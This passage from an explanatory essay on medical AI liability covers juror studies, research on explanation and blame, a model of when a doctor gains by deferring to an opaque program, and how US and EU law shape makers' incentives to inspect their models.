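| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups preferred a doctor who accepted standard advice to one who rejected it. The researchers call the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equivalent, but their margin for equivalence was generous. For the US public, it was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.7-point gap they found for standard advice. Their conclusion that fear of lawsuits need not keep doctors from using AI is reasonable as a claim about average opinion, but it offers less reassurance to a doctor facing a single jury.

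None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had seen an explanation. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) did, but in a hiring scenario. Simple explanations had no effect on how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users. When the explanation revealed that the decision depended on race or gender, people blamed both developers and users more. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake. If the hiring result carries over to medicine, an ordinary heat map would have little effect on blame, but one that plainly highlighted a chest drain could increase blame for both the maker and the doctor who relied on it.

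Participants in these studies read short summaries and mostly answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

### What the rules encourage people to do

Liability affects behavior before anyone is harmed, and doctors, hospitals and developers may all adjust to it, as *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out. Wei and colleagues model a doctor who cares only about avoiding liability and cannot tell whether an opaque program is right. If the doctor agrees with the program and it is wrong, the doctor bears a share *s* of the liability. If the doctor disagrees and the program is right, the doctor bears all of it. With *p* as the chance that the program is right, agreeing is the safer choice when:

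(1 − *p*) × *s* < *p*, or *p* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

A doctor who expects to bear half the liability should agree with any program that is right more than a third of the time, and even one who expects to bear all of it should agree with a program that is right more than half the time. "Routine" marks easily exceed both thresholds, because most patients don't have a collapsed lung. In a hospital where 2 percent of patients do, about 998 of every 1,000 routine marks from the drain-reading program would be right, despite its serious fault.

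The model does not account for the radiologist's ability to look at the X-ray. A visible collapse lowers the chance that the program is right, and a radiologist who ignored it would have a poor defense. The model applies better to outputs that doctors cannot check. Wei and colleagues argue that reliable explanations would let doctors use their own expertise again.

Makers worry that inspecting a model creates evidence for a future plaintiff, because US courts can order a company to hand over internal reports. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally keeps a patient from using a later repair to prove a defect, but it often does not protect the analysis that led to the repair. A maker that finds the drain feature has little to fear from its records if it retrains the program and documents the improvement, but it is at risk if it sells the program unchanged.

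False alarms complicate the use of internal evidence to decide liability, because a maker that runs many internal checks can expect some of them. Its best protection is to follow every alarm with an outcome test and keep both results. Some makers may decide that it is cheaper to skip the internal checks.

European law gives makers less reason to avoid inspecting their models. Many EU countries let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but courts judge this by the objective state of scientific knowledge, not by what the maker knew. As methods for inspecting networks improve, courts can treat more shortcuts as discoverable, even if the maker never looked for them. In the United States, a patient could make a similar argument in a negligence claim, although the maker could answer that reasonable care does not yet require unreliable inspection methods.

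A maker might also show explanations to clinicians to shift blame onto them. US law already tends to shift responsibility to doctors through the learned intermediary doctrine, which generally requires the maker of a prescription drug or device to warn the doctor rather than the patient. If a heat map highlighted a patient's bones and the doctor still accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia, the maker could argue that the error was visible on the screen.

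The doctor would have a good defense, because the standard of care depends on what reasonably careful colleagues would do, and the experiment with a deliberately biased pneumonia model is evidence that many of them would have made the same mistake. Michigan Engineering reports that explanations of this kind did not restore clinicians' accuracy in that experiment. In the European Union, shifting blame to the doctor would not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Under the new directive, a maker whose defective product contributed to the harm remains liable for all of it, even if a doctor's error contributed too. The maker can only try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital afterward.
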